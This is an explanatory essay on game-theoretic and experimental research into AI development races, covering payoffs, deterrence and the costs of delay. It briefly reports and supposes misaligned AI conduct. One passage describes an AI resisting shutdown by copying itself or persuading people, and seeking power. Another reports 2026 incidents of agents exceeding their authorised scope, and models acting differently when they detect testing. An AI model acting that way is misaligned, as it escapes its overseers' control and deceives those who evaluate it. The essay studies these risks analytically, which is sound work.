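Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of this game for money. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished, and used data from 338 in their main analysis. Each participant ran an imaginary company racing against one other. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the average race lasted nine rounds. The player who had advanced further by the end won 100 points, worth £2, on top of the round payoffs in the table above.

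A player who won or tied could then lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen UNSAFE, multiplied by a maximum risk that the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90% for different groups. The table shows expected earnings for players who never change their choice, and how often participants chose UNSAFE from the second round onwards.

| Maximum risk | Both SAFE | Both UNSAFE | UNSAFE against SAFE | SAFE against UNSAFE | Observed UNSAFE choices |
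|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56% |

At a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose UNSAFE can expect to earn about an eighth as much as two who always choose SAFE. Participants still chose UNSAFE more than half the time. A player who chooses UNSAFE once in nine rounds against a rival who always chooses SAFE finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize, with only a 10% chance of losing it. This could explain occasional UNSAFE choices, but not such frequent ones.

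Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would act more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. Neither prediction held up. Participants in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose UNSAFE significantly more often, but 69% of them came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group. Once the analysis accounted for nationality and earlier events in the race, the differences between the groups were no longer significant.

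A rival's last move better predicted a player's next choice. If a player had just chosen SAFE and the two were about level, seeing the rival choose UNSAFE multiplied the odds of an UNSAFE choice by about 1.8, which would turn a 50% chance into 65%. Another analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless overall than others, gives a factor of about 1.3 and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

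The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. Overall, players who were behind tended to choose UNSAFE more often than players who were ahead. In the main analysis, when both players had just chosen SAFE, each step of lead reduced the odds of an UNSAFE choice by about 26% (p = 0.048). Without an adjustment for players' first-round choices, the reduction was 21% and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.113). After choosing UNSAFE against a SAFE rival, players who were ahead chose UNSAFE slightly more often than those who were behind. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so a new experiment would have to confirm them.

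The design also limits what the results show about competition. Every participant had a rival, so there is no comparison group without one. The loser faced no setback, so at a maximum risk of 90% a player could do well by deliberately staying just behind. That strategy would offer no protection against a shared hazard. The experiment is therefore evidence that people respond to a reckless rival by taking more risk themselves when the risk is their own and the stakes are a few pounds. It doesn't test whether they would do so if a mistake could harm everyone.

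### Language models playing the race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. The researchers, who include the two who ran the human experiment, compared 60 records of play from each model with 340 from people. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose UNSAFE 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, was close to the human figure of 56%. The three Gemini models chose UNSAFE most often, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reaching 83%.

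The models also differed in how they responded to danger. For five of them, Pham and colleagues report UNSAFE choices at each maximum risk, based on 20 players per figure:

| Model | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

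Claude Opus 5 was more extreme, choosing UNSAFE almost every time at low risk and almost never at high risk. People's play varied much more. When Pham and colleagues sorted all the records into 11 common patterns, the human records covered all 11, while Claude Opus 5's covered only two. A model can therefore match people's average and play quite differently.

Instructions had the largest effect. Pham and colleagues described the executive of the imaginary company as having one of six attitudes to risk, from very cautious to very bold. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of UNSAFE choices by 50 to 98 percentage points in the seven models tested this way, five of which were in the main comparison. Human participants' attitudes to risk, measured before the game, had almost no relation to how they played. But the comparison is uneven, because the models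 were instructed how to act and the participants were not.

The experiments did not show clearly whether adding players makes UNSAFE choices more common. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose UNSAFE 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Each figure comes from only 30 races, and adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions. GPT-5-nano chose UNSAFE more often in last place than in the lead (33% against 20%) when it was assigned no attitude to risk, but less often in last place when it was told to be bold.

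The models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in a separate small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It was correct 97% of the time when recalling the rules, but only 22% when updating the state of the race after a move and 17% when working out an expected payoff. The models in the main comparison may well do better, but they weren't given the same test, so their choices could reflect arithmetic errors or associations with the words "safe" and "unsafe". The results are poor evidence about how companies behave. They matter more for a developer that lets AI agents decide which experiments to run or which checks to skip, because an agent's caution may depend heavily on the model and the wording of its instructions.

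### Time, learning and the choice to stay out

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team picks its level of safety once and can't change it. Real developers see accidents, near misses and each other's products, and can adjust, as several did in 2026 when they paused work after incidents. Learning about rivals can also change how hard a team tries. Emery and colleagues cite research by Bimpikis and others on longer contests, in which a team that has fallen behind tries harder if it can't see its rivals' progress. A single choice describes a hard takeoff better, because developers would have to rely on the precautions they had already taken.

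The model also makes the optimistic assumption that any team choosing s = 1 is certain to succeed. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, even the most careful team might reach only s = 0.6, and the risk would be at least 40% whoever won. Joint caution would then reduce the danger but not remove it. A disaster has a payoff of zero, the lowest possible, and the model doesn't assign a value to the world before the race, so it can't show whether the teams would have been better off if nobody had built the technology. A model in which racing has a negative expected value needs a different baseline.

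Finally, no team in the model can withdraw, although for some values withdrawing would be its best move. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, each chooses s = 0.5 and has an expected payoff of 0.375. If one could withdraw, the other would have no reason to hurry and could take full precautions, which would make its success certain. The team that withdrew would then get 1 − e = 0.5, more than it expected from racing. With e = 1 it would get nothing, so a team that sees a rival's success as no better than a disaster would still race.

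## What the winner of a hard takeoff would gain or lose

Whether a developer can reasonably consider a rival's success no better than a disaster depends on how the first superintelligence would help or harm its builder. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that racing exposes a country to three dangers: a rival may overtake it, the race may start a war, and humans may lose control of AI. The table compares these dangers with the outcome that racers hope for.

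| Outcome | Winner | Rival | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI escapes control | Loses everything | Loses everything | Lose everything |
| The winner controls the AI and dominates | Gains, though perhaps only a few people do | Loses its independence | Depend on the winner's goodwill |
| A rival attacks or sabotages first | Loses its project and perhaps a war | Keeps its independence if the attack stays limited | Lose if the attack leads to war |
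| The lead proves temporary | Gains for a few months | Catches up | Get the benefits and the risks of haste |

### When the AI escapes control

An AI that escapes human control is as dangerous to its developer as to the rival that came second, even if it isn't hostile to either. Training rewards an AI for what it does, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour, so developers may not learn which goal a system has until it meets a situation that training didn't cover. An AI that has learned to keep a factory's output figure high, instead of serving the factory's owner, would have a reason to acquire more power and materials than the owner would want. It would also have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it couldn't keep the figure high while off. A superintelligence might avoid being switched off by copying itself to other computers or persuading people to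 leave it running.

Expert opinion on the danger ranges from near certainty to doubt that the scenario makes sense. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a global ban on advanced AI and the computing infrastructure behind it. Bostrom (2026) writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they regard superintelligence as almost certain doom. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that people can't yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that viruses were also hard to conceive of before modern medicine. Some writers expect a superintelligence to adopt the values humans would hold if they were impartial and ideally rational, but Rendall and colleagues respond that an AI could understand what is right without choosing to do it.

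Most researchers are somewhere in between. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, which Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Such an AI might be too weak to do much damage, so this isn't an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence that year and concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that the danger was large or that there was none.

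Whether a hard takeoff will happen is a separate question from whether its winner would lose. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within two years and a 75% chance that it would do so within 30. Those answers are too old to be much use for judging current systems, but they show why overall estimates of risk can mislead. Someone who gives a hard takeoff a 5% chance, and disaster a 90% chance if it happens, puts the combined risk at only 4.5%. That person still expects the winner of a hard takeoff to lose, because that expectation depends on the 90% figure.

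In several incidents in 2026, developers' agents acted outside their authorised scope. Rendall and colleagues cite the resulting reports as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. The incidents show that current methods don't reliably keep agents within their instructions, but not that a more capable system would seek power for its own sake. The developers were also still able to intervene and pause some of their work. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the few known cases without knowing how many other agents behaved as intended. Still, good behaviour in tests offers only limited reassurance, because frontier systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour in response.

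Grace's comparison with cities hauling in wooden horses fits this outcome best. She asks whether seeing other cities do it is a good enough reason to put the biggest horse in your own town square. But the soldiers in a wooden horse attack the city that let them in, whereas an escaped superintelligence would threaten everyone, so a developer that held back could still fall victim to a rival's system. This difference strengthens the case for all developers stopping together but weakens the case for one stopping alone.

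### When the winner stays in control

If the AI does what its developer wants, how much the developer gains depends on how much being first matters. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but his descendants don't rule the world, and every developed country has electricity. Cars and computers followed the same pattern. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't. Alexander thinks most AI progress is more like the stealth bomber, where being behind means having slightly worse planes.

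Alexander argues that the AI race has a finish line only if takeoff is hard. In that case, a country six months behind could find overnight that its rival had technology from the distant future. But a developer would then have no chance to debug one version before a vastly more capable one replaced it, and everyone Alexander knows who believes in fast takeoffs expects disaster. His acquaintances aren't a representative sample, but he also objects, without relying on their views, that it is inconsistent to dismiss alignment because AI is an ordinary technology while insisting that winning is vital because AI is unlike any other.

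Alexander accepts that there is some reason to race, since an ordinary technological lead could decide a badly timed war. He also thinks that if somebody learned how to align AI, it would be better for them to reach the dangerous level before a careless competitor, though this gives developers a reason to hurry only after they have learned how to align it.

To achieve dominance, a state would have to overcome the threat of nuclear retaliation, perhaps by finding every missile submarine and mobile launcher or by building a missile defence that nothing could get through. Fearon argues that even a superintelligence would struggle against the available countermeasures. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, a critique by Arbel and Tokson (2026) published by Lawfare, points out that many of China's nuclear systems aren't networked, which makes them hard to disrupt through cyberattacks. Partial success wouldn't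 be enough. If a country has ten submarines at sea and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, its chance of destroying all ten is about 60%.

It is also unclear who would count as the winner. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a superintelligence able to defeat foreign armies would also give the few people in charge of it a decisive advantage at home. Those people might be a company's executives, a project leader or part of the national security establishment, and they could stage a coup much more easily. A race makes this worse because it favours speed and secrecy, which leave little room for public oversight. Most citizens of the winning country could therefore lose too.

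Alexander worries less about this because he expects a successful superintelligence to create so much wealth that rulers would have little reason to oppress anyone, unless they were sadists. Abundance would remove some motives for oppression, such as competition for scarce resources, but not the desire for status or revenge. Citizens who lost their freedom would have no way to get it back, so people who want their country to win in order to protect democracy need a stronger guarantee than the ruler's good character.

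### When a rival strikes first

A rival that expects to be dominated has a reason to act before the winner finishes. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a nuclear-armed state might see a limited attack on data centres or chip factories as less dangerous than permanent subordination. They argue that the United States could race without a serious risk of war only under one of three conditions:

- **Its rivals don't understand what superintelligence could do.** In that case they aren't racing to build it, and the United States has no need to hurry.
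- **It can hide the project.** This is unlikely, because rivals could monitor its electricity use, construction, supply chains and researchers.
- **Its rivals think they can win.** The race would then be very close, and the leader would have no spare time for safety.

Rivals will keep pace with the project if spies can steal its work. Security good enough to prevent the theft doesn't solve the problem, because it gives rivals more reason to attack.

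Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that a state would go to war over this. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might fail to destroy a rival's programme. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking another nuclear power over work that looks harmless. The danger of war would grow if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and its disputed status already raises fears of war.

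*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, treats the threat of sabotage as a possible source of stability. If each state knows that its rivals will disable any project that comes close to superintelligence, none has much reason to try to build it. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and keep missiles as a last resort. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a situation that may soon exist between major powers and suggesting ways to keep it stable, not advocating attacks.

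In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the proposal would work for long. Algorithms and chips would keep improving, so a state might eventually build superintelligence without the large data centres that make easy targets. Stronger defences against hacking and sabotage could also leave missiles as the only credible threat. A state might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed a rival was training a superintelligence there. Both sides also have to know where the limit is, and an AI project changes much faster than a nuclear arsenal.

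Deterrence could help alignment by buying time for safety research, but states might use that time to train AI systems to watch and outmanoeuvre their rivals, which could make the systems more inclined to seek power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think deterrence deserves further study, because racing also increases the risk of nuclear escalation. Rendall and colleagues cite a more dismissive essay by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, whose title says that mutual sabotage "probably won't work".

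If the sabotage stays limited, the rival benefits by keeping its independence. The developer loses its investment, but even that could be a good result if its AI was about to escape. A nuclear war would leave both countries far worse off than a slower project would have.

### When the lead doesn't last

A winner might keep control of its AI, avoid an attack and still see its rival catch up. Arbel and Tokson argue that knowledge about AI leaks so easily that a leader's progress can speed up its competitors. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The company kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, four months later. Leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades, but they depend on industrial capacity and manufacturing skill,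 which are much harder to copy.

The o1 example is less relevant to a developer that keeps its best AI in-house, though rivals might still steal the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale whose highest level would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and reaching level four or five would take far longer than a few months.

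Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether any single advance would be decisive. They imagine numbering AI systems by capability. A country with a level-30 system might overwhelm one with a level-15 system but have little advantage over one with a level-29 system. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and factories can't expand as quickly as software can improve.

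Recursive self-improvement could turn a short lead into a very large one. Arbel and Tokson doubt it, because returns usually diminish and rivals will catch up once their own AI starts to improve itself. The earlier example with k = 0.5, in which a six-month lead grew into a 108-fold gap in software, supports only part of their argument. The rival still reaches the leader's level six months later. If software can't improve much beyond that level, the gap then closes, and the leader's enormous advantage lasts only months.

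The leader's actions in those months therefore matter more than when it finishes. Arbel and Tokson write that a lasting military victory would mean conquering the rival, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. If that is what officials mean by winning, they should say so and let the public debate it. A leader unwilling to do any of these things will gain only a temporary advantage.

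In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a more peaceful use of a lead. The United States could use part of it for extra alignment work and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would neither attack beforehand nor refuse the terms. It also assumes the American government would make safety a priority. Aschenbrenner's plan gives a lead some value without conquest, but only if the leader is willing to give up part of it.

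### Whether a bigger prize brings bigger danger

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that the dangers of the race are greatest in the same circumstances that make winning it most valuable. If military capability improved gradually, rivals could keep up or intervene, so superintelligence would be decisive only if it produced a sudden leap. Such a leap would leave very little time to check whether methods of controlling AI still worked. Losing control of it would be catastrophic, because an AI that could defeat every army could also defeat its owner's. A rival that understood all this would also have a strong motive to attack.

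The first step is fairly convincing. A country with many more chips might pull ahead gradually over several years, but its rivals would see this and could steal its work or attack. Pulling ahead gradually would avoid much of the danger of losing control but create a danger of war.

Whether a fast takeoff would lead to loss of control is less certain. If a method that aligns one generation of AI also works on the next, a fast takeoff may be no harder to control than a slow one. Nobody knows whether such a method exists, and a race leaves less time to find out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that if racing makes AI development twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of capability before more capable ones replace them.

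A faster leap makes losing control more likely, but it also gives rivals less warning, and they can attack a project only if they see the leap coming. They would have to attack early, on weak evidence, or miss their chance. Adding the worst case for war to the worst case for control would therefore overstate the total risk.

Even if every step holds, the argument shows only that the prize and the danger grow together, not that the danger is larger. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a state would still race. The United States is about to build a superintelligence and believes it has a 90% chance of controlling it. It also believes there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. Racing then carries a 10% chance of the worst outcome and holding back a 20% chance, so the United States races.

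If racing also carries more than about an 11% chance of an equally bad war, holding back becomes the safer choice. The choice also depends on how bad the United States considers each outcome. If China would also have a 90% chance of controlling its AI, holding back leaves an 18% chance of Chinese dominance and a 2% chance that China loses control. Without the added risk of war, racing then makes sense only if the United States considers Chinese dominance at least 44% as bad as human extinction.

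People have disagreed about that comparison before. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expresses the opposite view. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, recalls the slogan and warns that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

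*The Manhattan Trap* makes a strong case that a race for a decisive advantage can't be safe. But it gives a state a selfish reason to stop alone only for some estimates of how likely each outcome is and how much the state values it, because a state that holds back may still be harmed if its rival rushes ahead. Whether joint restraint would be stable depends on how each side ranks the outcomes.

### What delay costs

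A slower takeoff also has victims. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases and ageing that an aligned superintelligence might cure. He compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, because they would keep the low death rate of healthy 20-year-olds. Launching immediately increases life expectancy if:

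(1 − risk of universal death) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching, and it assumes that a small chance of a very long life is a fair exchange for near-certain death. At a 96% risk of death, life expectancy rises from 40 years to 56, but only because the other 4% of outcomes bring such long lives. Few people would take that gamble, and Bostrom's later models account for this reluctance and for the option of waiting while AI becomes safer.

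People die during any delay. With 40 years left on average, a person has about a 2.5% chance of dying each year. If the risk from AI is 20%, waiting another year improves life expectancy only if it lowers that risk by at least about two percentage points. The table applies the same mortality figures to a risk that starts at 50% and falls by a fixed proportion each year. In the second row, for example, the risk falls to 45% after one year and 40.5% after two.

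| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Waiting to launch is pointless if safety progress is very slow, and a long wait is unnecessary if it is very fast. The best launch date also differs from person to person. Someone who is old or seriously ill has less to lose from an early launch and may not live to see a later one, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait longer.

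The model counts only people who are already alive. In a preface to the online version, Bostrom says he had also planned to consider humanity's long-term survival, and that choosing the best date overall would require considering other factors. One reader objected there that the calculation assumed away almost all moral and practical problems. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the calculation as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

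Including future generations can strengthen the case for delaying AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) argues that delay gives people more time to solve alignment but leaves them exposed for longer to other threats, such as engineered pandemics, that a superintelligence might prevent. If those threats carry a 0.2% chance of extinction each year, and a year's delay cuts the risk from AI from 20% to 19%, the delay improves humanity's chance of survival but lowers the life expectancy of people alive today. Two people could agree on all these probabilities and still disagree about the delay because one cares mainly about living people and the other mainly about the survival of humanity.

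In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause before using it fully, usually for months or a few years. He expects safety research to advance fastest during the pause, because researchers can then study the actual system. A developer with a rival close behind would find it hardest to stop at that point. Competition could therefore bring superintelligence sooner, as Bostrom often recommends, but remove the pause that makes his plan safer.

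## Why developers may race toward an outcome they expect to harm them

A developer can expect the race to end badly for it and still do better by joining than by staying out. Suppose four developers will race whatever a fifth does, and their haste creates a 20% chance of a catastrophe in which all five lose 100, even if the fifth stays out. If there is no catastrophe, one racer wins a prize worth 100 and the others get nothing. The fifth developer's expected loss is 20 if it stays out. If it joins and raises the chance of catastrophe to 25%, its expected loss from catastrophe is 25, but it has a one-in-five chance of the prize in the other 75% of cases, which is worth 15. Its overall expected loss is then 10, so it joins, even though all five would lose nothing if nobody built the technology.

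Staying out doesn't protect the fifth developer, because a catastrophe caused by its rivals would harm it anyway. It therefore only has to weigh its chance of winning the prize against the danger it would add by joining. If joining raised the chance of catastrophe above one in three, it would do better to stay out.

This reasoning may help explain why some people who run AI companies warn about the technology while building it. Wioletta Dziuda, who has modelled the race with two colleagues, says that companies facing a catastrophe either way "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins", according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches. Alternatively, an executive might think the danger is small, or trust their own company to be more careful than its rivals.

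### How many developers it takes

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays arrival. When more companies share the same total resources, each puts a larger part of its share into speed, so the risk rises. If the number of companies is below a critical level, a company can expect to gain when somebody reaches AGI, but above that level every company expects to lose and still races.

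The opening example also has a critical number. The table assumes that each developer in the race adds five percentage points to the chance of catastrophe.

| Developers racing | Chance of catastrophe | Each expects from racing | One expects if it stays out and the others race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 35 | −5 |
| 3 | 15% | 13 | −10 |
| 4 | 20% | 0 | −15 |
| 5 | 25% | −10 | −20 |
| 6 | 30% | −18 | −25 |

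The critical number of developers here is four, above which all of them would prefer that nobody built the technology. Each new racer reduces the others' chances of winning and makes a catastrophe more likely, while leaving them fully exposed to it. Yet with five or six developers, none would gain by dropping out while the others continued. Dropping out would be just as good as racing only if there were ten. Nobody knows whether the real number of frontier developers is above the critical number, because the critical number depends on the sizes of the prize and the risk.

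In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues, giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety reverses at the critical number. A simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose companies discount the future by 10% a year and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year. The race is then worth about half of a company's average payoff when AGI arrives. If everyone's resources double and the yearly chance rises to 20%, the race is worth about two-thirds of that payoff.

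- **Few companies:** If AGI's arrival is worth 12 to a company on average, the value of letting the race continue rises from 6 to 8. The company has less reason to rush out an unsafe system, so it can put more of the extra resources into safety.
- **Many companies:** If AGI's arrival is worth −12, letting the race continue becomes worse, falling from −6 to −8. Grabbing the prize now looks better by comparison, even at a higher risk, so more of the extra resources go into speed.

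Restricting chips could therefore backfire when there are only a few developers. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both speed and safety. The three researchers also see merit in a cautious public AI project, which could encourage private companies to slow down, and in credible commitments by individual companies. If one company can convince its rivals that it will go slower, they should slow down in response, and all may end up better off.

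In this model, companies also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone reduces the pressure to sacrifice safety. Axios reported that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the same month that its chief scientist warned about continuing at maximum speed. The release and the warning would both be rational in this model, but OpenAI may have reasoned differently.

### When two rivals are the most dangerous

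Polborn, one of the three researchers, had earlier reached a different conclusion about how the number of developers affects recklessness. In the model in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), each developer decides how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but if any developer goes past an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. Two rivals are more reckless than one developer alone, and also more reckless than a larger group, at least when the prize is small compared with the loss.

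In this model, a developer's chance of winning is its strength raised to the power α, divided by the sum of that quantity for all developers. If α is 1 and one of two equal rivals makes its technology 10% stronger, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52.4%. With ten equal rivals, its chance rises only from 10% to 10.9%, so it gains less by loosening its restrictions. Danger depends only on the loosest restrictions, so adding developers doesn't directly increase it. In the later model, adding companies draws resources away from safety. Which model is more realistic depends on whether the danger comes mainly from the most reckless developer or builds up across all of them.

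The exponent α measures how decisive an advantage is, and a high α can lead developers to take risks even when the possible loss is far larger than the prize. Suppose a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as winning would be good. With α at 1, one of two evenly matched rivals would accept about 0.2 percentage points of extra risk to become 10% stronger. With α at 20, it would accept about 3.4 points, because the same improvement would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 87%. Its rival can do the same, which puts them level again at a higher risk. If α is high enough, both drop all restrictions, however small the prize is.

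The developer that most wants to win sets the level of risk for everyone. Once it loosens its restrictions, everyone already faces the danger, so the others only reduce their own chances of winning by keeping theirs tight. A single developer that cares much less about safety can therefore cancel out the caution of several others.

Developers that make such trade-offs also need to know the risk. Despite his remark about slavery under the Nazis, Arthur Compton was later willing to accept a chance of up to about three in a million that an atomic bomb would destroy the Earth. Calculations put the chance slightly lower, and the Manhattan Project continued. Polborn considers that precision a fantasy because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model. An early hydrogen bomb, for example, was two and a half times as powerful as predicted because its designers had misjudged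 one ingredient of the fuel.

### When the size of the catastrophe stops mattering

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the risk of a shared catastrophe may not deter a race at all, however large the catastrophe would be. In the paper's model, two states compete to deploy an AGI worth V. The state that goes first pays a cost I, and the state that comes second gets a share S of the AGI's value. The AGI is safe with probability q, and otherwise each state loses D.

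leader's payoff = (1 − S)qV − (1 − q)D − I

follower's payoff = SqV − (1 − q)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − q)D, is the same in both lines. A state deploys once it prefers leading to following, and in that comparison the two losses cancel. What remains is:

deploy if V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S)q)

Suppose deployment costs 10, the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, the follower gains nothing, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 for each state. Each state will deploy if the AGI is worth more than 12.5, but the leader can expect to gain only if it is worth more than 37.5. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". If the AGI is worth 30, for example, the leader has an expected loss of 6 but deploys anyway, because being the follower would mean an expected loss of 20.

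| Cost of catastrophe to each state | A state deploys if V exceeds | The leader expects to gain if V exceeds | The two states together gain if V exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 200 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 112.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 512.5 |

The first threshold stays the same while the others rise, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which states deploy at an expected loss. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that doesn't launch its missiles can expect to survive. The harm from a nuclear war therefore counts only against attacking, and more destructive weapons raise the gain a state would need before it struck first.

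Tan doubts that a limited AI disaster would frighten developers into slowing down. Some people hope it would, as Chernobyl changed attitudes to nuclear power. If the disaster convinced both states that the loss from a catastrophe would be 1,000 rather than 100, they would still deploy once AGI was worth 12.5. It would have some effect if it lowered q, their estimate of the probability that AGI is safe. If q fell from 80% to 40%, the deployment threshold would double to 25. However, AGI would then have to be worth 175 before the leader could expect to gain, so the suicide region would be much wider. Tan thinks a disaster would help mainly by leading governments to change the payoffs.

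The prospect of a disaster could speed up the race if each state trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose a state thinks its own AGI would have an 85% chance of being safe and its rival's an 80% chance. Going first then has an added benefit of 5% of D, the harm from a disaster. Tan calls this benefit the saviour premium. If D is 100, the deployment threshold falls to about 6. If D is 1,000, the state would deploy an AGI that was worth nothing to it in order to stop its rival from deploying one. Both states can believe at the same time that their own AGI would be safer.

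The size of the catastrophe, D, is irrelevant to a state's decision only when the risk is exactly the same whoever deploys. If a state thinks catastrophe is five percentage points less likely when its rival deploys, it has a reason to stand aside, and that reason grows with D.

A more serious limitation is that Tan's deployment rule comes from comparing a state that deploys today with one whose rival deploys today. Safety improves with research time in his model, so if the rival would also wait a year, waiting would give both states a safer AGI, and the size of the catastrophe would matter again. His result therefore describes the last stage of a race, when a rival is about to deploy, and he accepts that the outcome can be different earlier. In a model that Abraham, Kavner and Moon built for RAND, states choose before the race begins, and joint restraint can be stable if the danger outweighs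 the advantage of going first.

The risk of a shared catastrophe can deter developers from racing when each can see and respond to what the other does. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that can change their speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the more capable company's AI gets ahead of what is safe, both companies face a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the two are level and only slightly past the safe point, both pause. If they are far past it, both race, perhaps because safety research would take too long to catch up. They can still end up racing even when safety research advances very fast.

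### Making the first mover pay, or share

In Tan's model, losses shared by all developers cancel out, but a penalty that only the leader pays does not. He proposes that a regulator require developers to put up money before they deploy, either in escrow or through a catastrophe bond funded by investors. A developer that deployed without an independent safety certificate would forfeit the money whether or not anything went wrong, because a disaster might leave nobody to collect a penalty afterwards.

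The penalty has to be 2D to make states wait until they can expect a combined gain, because the leader doesn't count its rival's losses. In the example with D at 100, a penalty of 200 raises the deployment threshold from 12.5 to 62.5. A penalty of 50 still helps, but raises it only to 25.

This formula differs from Tan's proposal in when the leader pays. In the formula, it pays only if its AGI turns out to be unsafe, which has a 20% chance here. Under the proposal, it would certainly lose its deposit if it deployed without a certificate. A certain loss of 40 would affect its decision as much as a 20% chance of losing 200, so the deposit could be smaller. For human extinction, though, even the smaller deposit would be far more than a developer could raise. Tan accepts that the full amount is impossible in that case, and that a state might willingly forfeit even a large deposit in return for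 dominance.

Sharing the AGI's value weakens the motive for going first. If the follower gets 40% of it, the deployment threshold in the same example rises to 62.5 without any penalty. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000, the follower needs about 49%. With an equal split, going first brings no advantage, so the states have no reason to hurry.

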